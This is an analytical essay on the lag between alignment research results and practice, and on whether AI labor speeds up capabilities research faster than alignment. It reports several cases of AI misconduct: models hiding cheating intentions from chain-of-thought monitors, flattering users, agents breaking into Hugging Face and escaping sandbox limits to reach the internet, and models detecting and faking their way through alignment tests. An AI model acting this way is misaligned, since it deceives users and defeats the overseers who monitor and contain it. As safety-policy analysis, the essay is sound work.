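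Anthropic's classifiers moved from research into use much faster. They are separate models that read what goes into and comes out of Claude and block requests for help with, for example, chemical weapons. An early version refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. The version Anthropic described in January 2025 raised refusals in ordinary use by less than half a percentage point and added about a quarter to running costs. The company released Claude Opus 4 with such classifiers in May. The lag was short partly because Anthropic both did the research and made the product. A classifier also works outside the main model, so Anthropic could install it without retraining Claude.

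Interpretability took longer to become part of safety testing. In October 2023 Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of a tiny language model into thousands of mostly understandable features. Seven months later they did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. By September 2025 the company was using such features in its pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, to study whether the model behaved well partly because it had noticed it was being tested. This was a first use of a research method to supplement the ordinary behavioral tests, and the company did not yet rely on it routinely.

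Sometimes a practice comes before the research result that supports it. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. When OpenAI released its first such model in September 2024, it said that it had not trained the chain of thought to comply with its policies, because it wanted the model to think freely. Six months later, it published strong experimental evidence for this choice. Models that developers punished for writing down an intention to cheat often kept cheating but stopped writing down the intention. Companies can act on an argument before anyone has tested it, which has little downside when the safer choice is to leave something out of training. Medicine has worse examples of acting before testing. Morris and colleagues mention a heart drug that doctors gave widely for 25 years without evidence that it worked.

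The last row in the table is a result that a developer knew about and didn't act on. In October 2023 researchers at Anthropic showed that people, and the models trained to predict their preferences, sometimes choose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, using an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company explained that it had researched flattery but had no specific test for it in its release process. It said it had released the update because users in a trial seemed to like it, despite some expert testers' doubts. Agents would not have helped much, because the research already existed and a test would have been easy to write. OpenAI had not made passing such a test a condition of release.

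### From proposal to enforcement

The European Union's AI Act is the longest case with exact dates. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Duties for companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began a year later, but the Commission could not fine these companies until 2 August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, so lawmakers had to rework the rules during the negotiations to cover a kind of product that few of them had planned for.

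The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will take longer still. They were due in August 2026, but the EU has moved most of them to 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside products such as toys and medical devices to 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of the technical standards that companies need to show compliance, and of the national authorities that have to apply them. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. The postponement itself took eight months to pass, from November 2025 to July 2026.

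AI labor could help to write a standard, since much of the work consists of drafting, comparing and testing. But a standard is also an agreement between companies and countries with different interests, and a faster draft doesn't settle their disagreements. Enforcement also needs people. Under its August 2026 powers, the Commission can demand documents, gain access to models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). About three dozen people would do much of this work, 36 according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) and 38 according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026).

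American states have been quicker, partly because their laws are narrower. Illinois will be the first to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Legislators introduced the bill in January 2025 and passed it in May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), and the governor signed it on 6 July (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028, almost 18 months after the signing. MultiState expects people in AI safety to use that time to build the auditing expertise the law requires (*State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

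New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to report on how they handle severe risks, passed the legislature in June 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. Fisher Phillips explains that the interval gives the state time to set up an oversight office and companies time to prepare. The state also used part of it to rewrite the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the governor's complaint that the bill put broad duties on companies "without adequate specificity". The amended version is weaker than the one legislators first passed. It defines a large developer by revenue instead of computing power, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that it cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

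In all three places, a substantial part of the lag comes after lawmakers have decided. Some of that time goes to compliance work such as writing documentation, which AI agents could do quickly, and legislators who believed this could choose shorter notice periods. The rest goes to hiring and training auditors and earning the trust of their clients and the public, and the limits on building a track record apply to human auditors too.

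### Responses within weeks

Some changes in 2026 came much faster. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 18 August OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September another of its models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, cut off their internet access, set teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, less than a month after the incident.

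OpenAI could act quickly for several reasons. It could decide without negotiating with anyone. Stopping a training run needs no new knowledge, and the company could reverse the decision whenever it liked. The incidents were public, so doing nothing would have been embarrassing. The repairs were also familiar security work, in which AI agents are useful because a program can check whether an escape attempt has succeeded. OpenAI also withdrew the flattering GPT-4o quickly for similar reasons, since it only had to restore the previous version.

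But a company can act this fast only by shortening or skipping some of the usual steps. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that examined OpenAI's internal safeguards, reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations said they had not verified the patches. The pauses also did more to improve the models' containment than their aims. A company can tighten containment in a week without learning why its agents kept trying to get around it.

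Governments can also move quickly when a law is already on its way. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that EU lawmakers added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, to the Commission's proposal to postpone the high-risk rules. They agreed on the text in May 2026, and the ban applied from 2 December, seven months after the agreement and just over a year after the original proposal. The harm was obvious, few people wanted to defend the product, and lawmakers could add the ban to a proposal already under way.

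The Commission also began using its new powers over general-purpose models within weeks, though five years of lawmaking had to come first. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August, three weeks after the powers began. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

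These cases are a poor guide to how quickly a warning from research alone would change practice, because each of the fast responses followed visible harm or a public failure. If an agent's paper showed that next year's model will probably deceive its users, the developer would have to make sacrifices now to prevent something that hasn't happened.

### What a fixed lag costs when AI speeds up

Suppose a result takes six months to change practice. If AI capabilities improve at their old rate, the developer spends six months' worth of progress without the benefit of the result. If they improve twice as fast, the same six months contain a year's worth of progress at the old rate. In general, a lag of L months at v times the old rate covers

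L × v months of old-rate progress.

A doubling is plausible. Pistillo and colleagues cite a METR report which estimates that internal AI systems are probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only one company and one kind of task.

The table applies the calculation to future lags as long as three of those above.

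| A future lag as long as | Time | At twice the old rate | At five times the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | 4 months | 8 months | 1 year 8 months |
| Illinois's audits, from signature to start | 18 months | 3 years | 7 years 6 months |
| The EU AI Act, from proposal to fines | 5 years 3 months | 10 years 6 months | 26 years |

The same AI labor that speeds up capabilities might speed up adoption as well. Suppose again that a share h of the time goes to waiting, and that AI makes the rest v times as fast. The lag then covers

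L × (1 + h(v − 1)) months of old-rate progress.

With a six-month lag of which a third is waiting, this comes to eight months at twice the old rate and 24 months at ten times. It would stay at six months only if h were zero. So a developer that automates adoption as thoroughly as capabilities research still falls further behind if any part of adoption requires waiting.

In medicine, a lag mostly postpones a benefit. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that the yearly health return on British heart research would be 6% with a lag of 25 years and 13% with a lag of ten. That loss is large, but a heart drug that arrives late still works on the disease it was developed for. An alignment method may arrive after the model it was designed for has been replaced. If a company releases a new model every two months, a method that takes six months to adopt reaches the third model after the one its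 inventors studied.

How much the delay matters depends on the method. Some of the agents' fixes for known failures kept their gains on models several times larger. For such methods, delay does little harm beyond what the earlier models do in the meantime. A method that depends on how one model works may be useless by the time anyone adopts it. If faster AI brings a result forward by two years, though, a developer is still better off despite a six-month lag. The calculation shows only that the lag takes up a growing share of the time saved.

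### Preparing before the result arrives

A developer can start preparing for a result before it arrives. The best evidence for this comes from vaccines. A vaccine usually takes more than ten years to develop, but the first COVID-19 vaccines won approval in December 2020, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney, Wooding and colleagues, 2020), written while the trials were still under way, lists four ways to shorten a lag: spending more, doing steps in parallel, starting a step before the previous one has succeeded, and improving procedures.

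The vaccine came quickly in large part because researchers had spent years before the pandemic on the steps that did not depend on knowing the virus. Sarah Gilbert's team at Oxford had already worked on a vaccine against a related coronavirus and had developed a general vaccine design that could carry new genetic material. An international fund set up in 2017 had paid for research on an unknown future illness that planners called "Disease X".

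Alignment research could use the same approach. Suppose a six-month lag consists of two months for replication, three for engineering and one for the company's decision. If the engineers start as soon as the result appears, while others are still replicating it, the lag falls to four months. If the company's leaders have also agreed in advance what evidence would lead them to adopt the method, the decision takes almost no time and the lag falls to about three months. If research is moving twice as fast as before, about as much progress happens in those three months as used to happen in six.

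Starting the engineering before a result has been replicated wastes effort if the result turns out to be wrong. If two in five results fail to replicate, two-fifths of the early engineering is lost. Human engineers are scarce, so companies have had good reason to wait. AI labor changes this, because agents can prepare ten methods for production and throw six away for very little money. Parallel labor can't shorten the serial steps of adoption, but it can let some of them overlap. Safety testing of the final model still has to wait until the method is in it.

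Anthropic's classifiers are a modest example of such preparation. In 2023, the company committed to stronger safeguards before releasing any model that might seriously help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Its researchers therefore knew which product their method was for, and what it had to achieve, long before they had a method that worked.

Preparation is harder for results that nobody expects. The vaccine makers knew that the next epidemic might well come from a coronavirus, and their general method suited the one that came. A developer can prepare for a better test of deception because it already knows where the test would go in its release process. It can't prepare in the same way for a discovery that its whole approach to training is mistaken. Such a discovery might require a new training run, new staff and a new product plan, and the developer would have to begin most of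 this work afterward.

Preparation also depends on the work being done on time. The EU left two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of its high-risk rules, largely so that others could write the standards and set up the authorities, but the standards and authorities were both late. A regulator can reduce the risk of delay by starting on the parts that don't depend on the final text. Illinois, for instance, could begin training and testing auditors on today's models well before the first compulsory audit in 2028.

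## Whether capabilities research meets the same limits

Alignment methods have to be ready before AI systems become capable enough for misalignment to be disastrous, and the pace of capabilities research determines when that happens. If AI labor made alignment research ten times as fast but capabilities research twenty times as fast, the methods could still come too late.

### Why relative speed matters

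Suppose that, at the old pace, developers would reach a dangerous level of capability in ten years and finish the alignment work they need by then in eight. Seven and a half of those eight years are research that AI can speed up, and the other half year is a fixed delay, such as an adoption lag.

| Pace of capabilities research | Pace of alignment research | Time available | Time alignment needs | Margin |
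|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Old pace | 10 years | 8 years | 2 years |
| 2 times | 2 times | 5 years | 4 years 3 months | 9 months |
| 10 times | 10 times | 1 year | 1 year 3 months | 3 months too late |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 5 years | 5 years 6 months | 6 months too late |
| 2 times | 3 times | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years |

Without the fixed delay, an equal speedup would never change the outcome, because alignment research would always take three-quarters of the time available. With the delay, the share of time left over shrinks as research speeds up and reaches zero at a fivefold speedup. It reaches zero sooner if capabilities research speeds up more than alignment research. If capabilities research doubles its pace, alignment research must run at least 1.67 times as fast as before to finish in time.

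Paul Christiano believed in 2020 that a uniform speedup would matter little for alignment. The example supports this view as long as the fixed delays are short compared with the time left. But AI labor may not speed up alignment and capabilities research equally, because extra copies help only where researchers can divide the work.

Also in 2020, someone asked on an online forum whether AI safety research is less parallelizable than capabilities research. If it is, the same increase in AI labor speeds up capabilities research more. Suppose λ, which describes the loss from duplicated effort, is 0.75 for capabilities research and 0.5 for alignment. Ten times as many researchers in each field would make capabilities research 5.6 times as fast and alignment research 3.2 times as fast. In the example, developers would reach the dangerous level after a year and nine months, and the alignment work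 would take two years and ten months. These values of λ are only illustrative, but a modest difference between the fields is enough to turn a two-year margin into a one-year delay.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI has sped up capabilities research comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its report on 5 November 2026. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Zvi quotes the report at length in his newsletter, thezvi.

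In public, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's progress on the index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate for well-specified tasks is also that the pace has roughly doubled, though its staff would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

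METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the contributions add up, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and rarely makes important advances by itself, although METR saw signs that this could soon change.

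Employees gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls answered with little effort. The 12-fold figure could still be consistent with the much lower one, because by Amdahl's law, a company whose people work 12 times as fast on 55% of a chain of steps, and no faster on the rest, finishes the chain twice as fast. Capabilities research would then face the same kind of serial limit as alignment research.

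METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This is surprising if it holds, because Forethought's interviewees had expected a shortage of experiment compute. But METR is not confident in this conclusion, and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's own team had not expected a large one either.

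The 1.9 figure could be too high because the index consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and some of the gains may have had nothing to do with AI. It could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months. The result depends partly on unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 without the newest of them, and Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

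Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and could state its conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about the reasons for its conclusions. In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to verify, but argues that explaining what drives the speedup would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, finds it hard to say exactly how much AI is helping, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

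The index measures capabilities, so it can't show whether alignment research at Anthropic sped up by more or less than 1.9 times. The example depends on the ratio of the two speedups, and METR's report gives only the one for capabilities.

### When progress would keep speeding up without more people or chips

A doubled pace could be a one-time increase, or the start of a process in which each improvement speeds up the next. In the second case, fixed delays would soon take up most of the time left for alignment. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out what separates the two cases. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

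In their basic model, better algorithms let a company train a more capable model with the same chips, and the more capable model helps to find still better algorithms. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

φ + r × m > 1.

Here φ describes how past progress affects further progress, as in the growth equation economists use. The number m is the percentage by which a model's capability rises when its algorithms become 1% more efficient, and r is the percentage by which research on algorithms speeds up when the model's capability rises by 1%. If φ is 0.4 and m is 0.5, progress slows when r is below 1.2 unless people or chips are added, because ideas get harder to find more quickly than AI gets better at finding them.

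Cunningham and his co-authors then made a rough estimate from public data. They calculated that the condition holds if each one-point rise on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point compounds to a fourfold gain, while 9% compounds to about 2.4 times. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough but was getting stronger and might pass the threshold soon.

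METR's report, published seven weeks later, makes that more likely but doesn't show that it has happened. The main reason is that METR saw no bottleneck, and a shortage of compute or data would reduce r. The rise in self-reported productivity is weak evidence for the same conclusion. But METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so compute could still have been growing, and Anthropic has also been hiring quickly. An acceleration that happens while staff and chips are increasing doesn't show what would happen if both stopped growing. Cunningham works at METR, so the two estimates don't come from opposing groups.

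Tadepalli estimated a similar threshold in October. In his model, progress runs away only if two returns to research are both above 1. One measures how quickly research increases the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, which he estimates at 1.07. The other measures how quickly research removes the limit set by tasks that only people can do, which he estimates at 3.45. Both estimates are so uncertain that the true values could be below 1. Progress ran away in 49% of his simulations. The biggest unknown is how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

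An acceleration in capabilities research can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the work and leaves another unchanged. If training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Capabilities research thus has its own steps that are hard to speed up, and a spurt that ends at one of them would give alignment research time to catch up.

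### Why capabilities research may gain more

Cunningham and his co-authors expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run on fewer chips, and least where it takes many, as in choosing a new design for a neural network. Their prediction is about capabilities research, but it applies more strongly to alignment, which has more fuzzy tasks. An agent that claims to have made a program faster can time it, but nobody can measure a model's honesty so directly.

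Alignment tests are also losing some of their value. In November METR researchers had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. METR's *Notes* report that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task is an obvious honeypot (a planted opportunity to misbehave). Good behavior is easier to fake than ability, so this weakens alignment tests more than capability tests.

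Cunningham et al. separate "narrow" capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so models could become much better at making their successors without becoming much better at judging whether those successors are safe. This would be an especially bad kind of acceleration for alignment. METR's speedup figure for well-specified tasks is compatible with this scenario, and METR is unsure how far the speedup extends to broader work.

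Revenue creates another feedback loop for capabilities research, because a more capable model earns more and the company can spend that money on chips and data for the next one. Alignment research gets some of the new chips only if the company decides to allocate them to it.

### Why the gap may be small

Much alignment work is as easy to measure as capabilities work, including the ten known failures and the weak-to-strong problem on which agents did well. Companies also have commercial reasons to do some of this work, since customers don't want a model that cheats on its tests or lies about having finished. Better coding agents should help this part of alignment research about as much as they help capabilities research.

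Capabilities researchers have trouble with evaluation too. METR found in March that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. A developer that optimizes for such tests gets a higher score but overestimates how useful its model is. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did badly on a question about data drift as well as on one about personas, which suggests that open-ended research is hard for them whether or not it concerns alignment. Still, user complaints usually expose mistakes about capabilities sooner than mistakes about safety.

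Alignment research may even be less limited by computing power than capabilities research. Many alignment experiments run on small models, while capabilities researchers often need results from near the largest scale. If chips are scarce and labor is a poor substitute for them, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates implies, adding many AI researchers would soon leave capabilities teams waiting for chips, while alignment teams could keep working. METR expected no such shortage at Anthropic within a year, which weakens this argument for now.

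Capabilities research has also used up some of its easiest gains. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data, each of which a field can discover only once. Far fewer people have worked on alignment, so it may have more easy gains left, though this is a guess. Soares would answer that the most important gains were never going to be easy.

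These arguments mostly concern different parts of alignment research, so an average speedup for the whole field can hide the problem. In the example, five and a half of the seven and a half years could be measurable work, which speeds up exactly as much as capabilities research, and the other two could be fuzzy work. The half-year delay remains. The table shows how fast the fuzzy work has to go for alignment to be ready in time.

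| Pace of capabilities research and measurable alignment work | Time available | Pace the fuzzy work needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 7 years 8 months | Less than the old pace |
| 2 times | 5 years | 1.1 times the old pace |
| 3 times | 3 years 4 months | 2 times |
| 5 times | 2 years | 5 times |

METR's range for Anthropic runs from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, people could do the fuzzy work at their old pace and have time left over. At 3, AI would have to double their speed on that work, where agents have so far helped least.

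## Whether delay and AI labor replace or reinforce each other

A company whose alignment work will finish too late can slow down its capabilities research, put more AI agents on alignment, or do both. Some people think that enough AI labor would make a slowdown unnecessary. Others think a slowdown helps most when many AI researchers can use the extra time.

Let T be the time left before AI becomes dangerous, which a delay lengthens, and let L be the amount of AI labor working on alignment. In economics, T and L are substitutes if having more of one lowers the value of a little more of the other, as owning a raincoat makes an umbrella less useful. They are complements if having more of one raises the value of a little more of the other, as having batteries makes a flashlight more useful.

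### A project with a hard floor

In a small version of Soares's toy model, a project needs a two-year chain of steps that nobody can shorten, plus 1,000 person-years of work that can be done in parallel. With L workers and T years, it succeeds if T is at least two and L × T is at least 1,000.

| Workers | Years available | Result | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.9 | Fails | Five more weeks |
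| 250 | 3 | Fails | One more year, or 84 more workers |
| 250 | 1.5 | Fails | Six more months together with 250 more workers |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | Succeeds | Nothing |

The team with 5,000 workers and 1.9 years has almost ten times the labor it needs but too little time, so another million workers wouldn't help. The team with three years has more than the minimum time, and only the unfinished parallel work is holding it back. Either another year or 84 more workers would be enough to finish that work, so time and labor are substitutes for this team. The team with 1.5 years needs both six more months and 250 more workers to succeed. The extra time alone would leave half the parallel work undone, and the extra workers alone couldn't shorten the chain, so time and labor are complements for this team.

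People who agree about how alignment research works can therefore disagree about delay, because they differ on how long the chain is and how much labor is coming. If AI agents think fast enough to cut the chain to one year, the team with 1.9 years succeeds with months to spare.

### A smooth case

Real research doesn't go from certain failure at 23 months to certain success at 24. A smoother formula, which is only an illustration, makes progress P grow with both time and labor, and makes the chance of success S grow with progress:

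P = T·L^λ

S = 1 − e^(−P/c)

Here λ is the exponent for duplicated effort, and c is the problem's difficulty. When P equals c, the chance of success is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Nobody has measured c for alignment.

The value of a little more time is the rate at which S rises with T:

∂S/∂T = (L^λ/c)·e^(−P/c).

To see whether more labor raises or lowers this value, we differentiate it with respect to L:

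∂²S/∂T∂L = (λL^(λ−1)/c)·e^(−P/c)·(1 − P/c).

Every factor before the last bracket is positive, so the sign depends on 1 − P/c. Time and labor are complements when P is below c, which means the chance of success is under about 63%, and substitutes when P is above c.

Extra AI labor raises the value of a month of delay by letting researchers get more done in it, but also lowers that value by leaving less risk for the month's work to remove. The gain in output matters more when failure is still likely, but once success is likely, so little risk remains that more output hardly helps.

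The table uses λ = 0.5 and c = 10, with labor in units of today's workforce, so L = 100 means a hundred times today's workforce. The last column instead assumes that the whole first year goes to serial steps and produces no progress until it is over.

| Labor (L) | Chance of success after one year | After two years | Points the second year adds | Points it adds if the first year is a serial floor |
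|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 39.3% | 63.2% | 23.9 | 39.3 |
| 100 | 63.2% | 86.5% | 23.3 | 63.2 |
| 400 | 86.5% | 98.2% | 11.7 | 86.5 |
| 900 | 95.0% | 99.8% | 4.7 | 95.0 |

(The gains are calculated from unrounded figures.) Without a floor, a second year adds 8.6 percentage points for a small workforce, 23.3 for one 100 times as large and 4.7 for one 900 times as large. The 63% threshold applies to small additions of time, but a full extra year adds the most, 25 points, when the first year alone gives an even chance of success, because the second year then removes much of the remaining risk.

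If the research takes at least a year however much labor is added, the result reverses for large workforces. With 900 times today's labor, the second year is then worth 95 points instead of 4.7. Even a short stretch of work that labor can't speed up can therefore greatly weaken the case for replacing delay with labor. That stretch could come from a training run, building a track record on slow outcomes, or an adoption lag.

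The answer also depends on what people want to achieve. If they care about progress itself, time and labor are always complements in this formula, since P is their product. If they care about the chance of success, the two become substitutes past 63%. And if they will accept only a tiny risk, the last few points matter a great deal. With 900 times the labor, the second year cuts the chance of failure from 5% to 0.25%, which someone who won't accept more than 1% would consider essential. To bring the chance of failure down to r, researchers need

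T = (c/L^λ)·ln(1/r) years.

With L = 100, cutting risk to 10% takes 2.3 years and cutting it to 1% takes 4.6 years. Every further tenfold cut takes another 2.3 years. If there were no floor, a hundred times more labor would divide all these periods by ten. So labor can replace delay in the everyday sense of reaching the same level of safety sooner, even when it also makes each extra month more valuable.

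The value of a second year of delay depends on the difficulty of the problem, c, which nobody knows. With L = 100, a second year adds almost nothing if c is 1, because the first year was enough. It adds 23.3 points if c is 10 and one point if c is 1,000. With L = 10,000, it adds almost nothing if c is 1 or 10, but 8.6 points if c is 1,000. More labor therefore makes delay less useful for problems of moderate difficulty and more useful for very hard ones. For someone who expects abundant AI labor, the case for delay depends mostly on how likely alignment is to be very hard.

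Delay also does harm that the formula leaves out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a year's delay could lead to many deaths that AI would have prevented. If a year of delay were as bad as a five-percentage-point drop in the chance of success, a second year of delay would be worthwhile at L = 100 but not at L = 900, unless there were a serial floor.

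Some benefits of delay have little to do with research. A writer on an online forum distinguishes the order in which technologies arrive from how soon they arrive. If the only aim is to have safety methods before dangerous AI, faster safety research works as well as slower AI. But institutions and norms also need time to develop, and Amodei wants more time for public deliberation about how people use AI. More alignment researchers are a poor substitute for this time.

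### Early months and late months

The formula treats labor as constant, but AI companies expect to have far more of it later. A month of delay just before AI becomes dangerous could therefore allow much more research than a month now.

Lukas Finnveden tried to quantify this in 2023. He imagined a cautious group of developers with a lead of some months over everyone else. The group keeps pace with its competitors until going further would risk an AI takeover, then stops improving its models and uses them for alignment research until the others catch up. He estimated that a month of lead would provide as much labor as 15,000 researchers working for 15 months, or about 19,000 person-years. The field's roughly 600 full-time researchers in 2025 did about 50 person-years of work a month, so a month of lead would provide about 375 times as much labor.

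Duplicated effort would make the ratio of progress smaller. With λ = 0.5, having 25 times as many researchers makes progress five times as fast. If the researchers also think 15 times as fast and never wait for anything, progress is another 15 times as fast, and a late month is worth 75 of today's. If researchers working at human speed would spend a fifth of their time waiting, thinking 15 times as fast speeds up their work only about fourfold, and a late month is worth about 20 of today's.

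These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Finnveden based them on the chips of early 2023 and said he had more or less made up the number of tokens equivalent to a second of a researcher's work. For a model trained with a thousand times as much computing power in four months, his estimate rises to 1.5 million researchers. Anthropic's fleet of agents is already larger than his 15,000, but his calculation applies only if each agent can safely replace a good researcher.

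He also listed ways the plan could fail. If human supervisors have to approve the work, their speed or number may limit it. If somebody steals the leader's models, the whole lead disappears at once, and building them will mainly have helped less cautious developers. The company may have to sell access to its models to pay for training them, which leaks information about how they work. He thought that a slowdown by all developers would be much safer than one developer using up its lead under pressure.

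Hurrying now doesn't lengthen a later pause, even if late months are much better for research. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, made this point in 2023 about what he called endgame safety, meaning research done once AGI exists or is very close. He compared bringing the endgame forward by some years to putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for those years. They would do the same work in the endgame, but they would lose everything they could have done while they slept. Ideas that need years to develop and win acceptance would suffer most.

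A developer could benefit from hurrying if that increased its lead, because it could then pause for longer. This works only if competitors don't speed up in response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei thinks a company can do more to raise the industry's safety standards when it is in front, but he acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

If developers stop training larger models while chip factories keep running, they will have more chips when they resume and could make up some of the lost time in one jump. That jump would be especially bad for work that has to learn from each generation of models. This applies to both early and late pauses, but an early pause leaves developers more time to catch up.

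Work on a serial chain is less affected by the timing of a delay. If a chain can begin today and AI can't speed it up, a month of delay gives it one more month, whether the delay comes now or just before the danger, because the thousands of agents available late don't help. But the chain loses every month before somebody starts working on it. By contrast, early months don't help a chain that starts with an experiment on a very advanced model.

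Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, considered the timing of work against existential risks in general in 2014. He found one strong reason to work late, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so early work may go into the wrong problem. But he also found four reasons to work early:

1. Early work can set the course for everything that follows.
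2. Researchers who improve their skills early can use them for longer.
3. A field that grows early has more people later.
4. Some work has serial depth, so it has to start early to finish in time.

He concluded that people should focus first on setting direction, improving themselves and building the field, and do more of the research on specific risks later.

AI labor weakens his second and third reasons. A company can copy a skilled agent in minutes, so it has less need to spend ten years recruiting and training people, except those who will judge the agents' work. The first reason becomes stronger, because a good choice of direction would guide a million agents instead of a few hundred people. Finnveden similarly thought that much of the value of present research might come from learning enough to give later AI researchers well-defined problems. This early work needs little labor, but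 agents can't make good use of the late months without it.

### What a waiting period buys

Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. On these estimates, about 1.5 to 3 of the extra months would come after AI can do all AI research, when there is the most AI labor to use them. At Finnveden's rate, that is 28,000 to 56,000 person-years of labor.

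The company would decide whether the labor went to alignment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's commitment for its own 14-day version of the delay, which covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The new model could therefore spend the two weeks on alignment research, which would give alignment both more time and more labor. However, a model fresh from training has no track record, so the company would have less reason to trust its work than any other researcher's.

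Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, calculates that 14 days for each of six more generations would add up to only 84 days before AI is beyond anyone's control. Lifland expects a smaller delay from a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, about two weeks for full automation of AI research and about four for the more advanced AI. This is probably because older models would keep doing the research in the meantime. Lifland calls the commitment non-negligible, partly because the company would be practicing a technique it may later need to use for longer.

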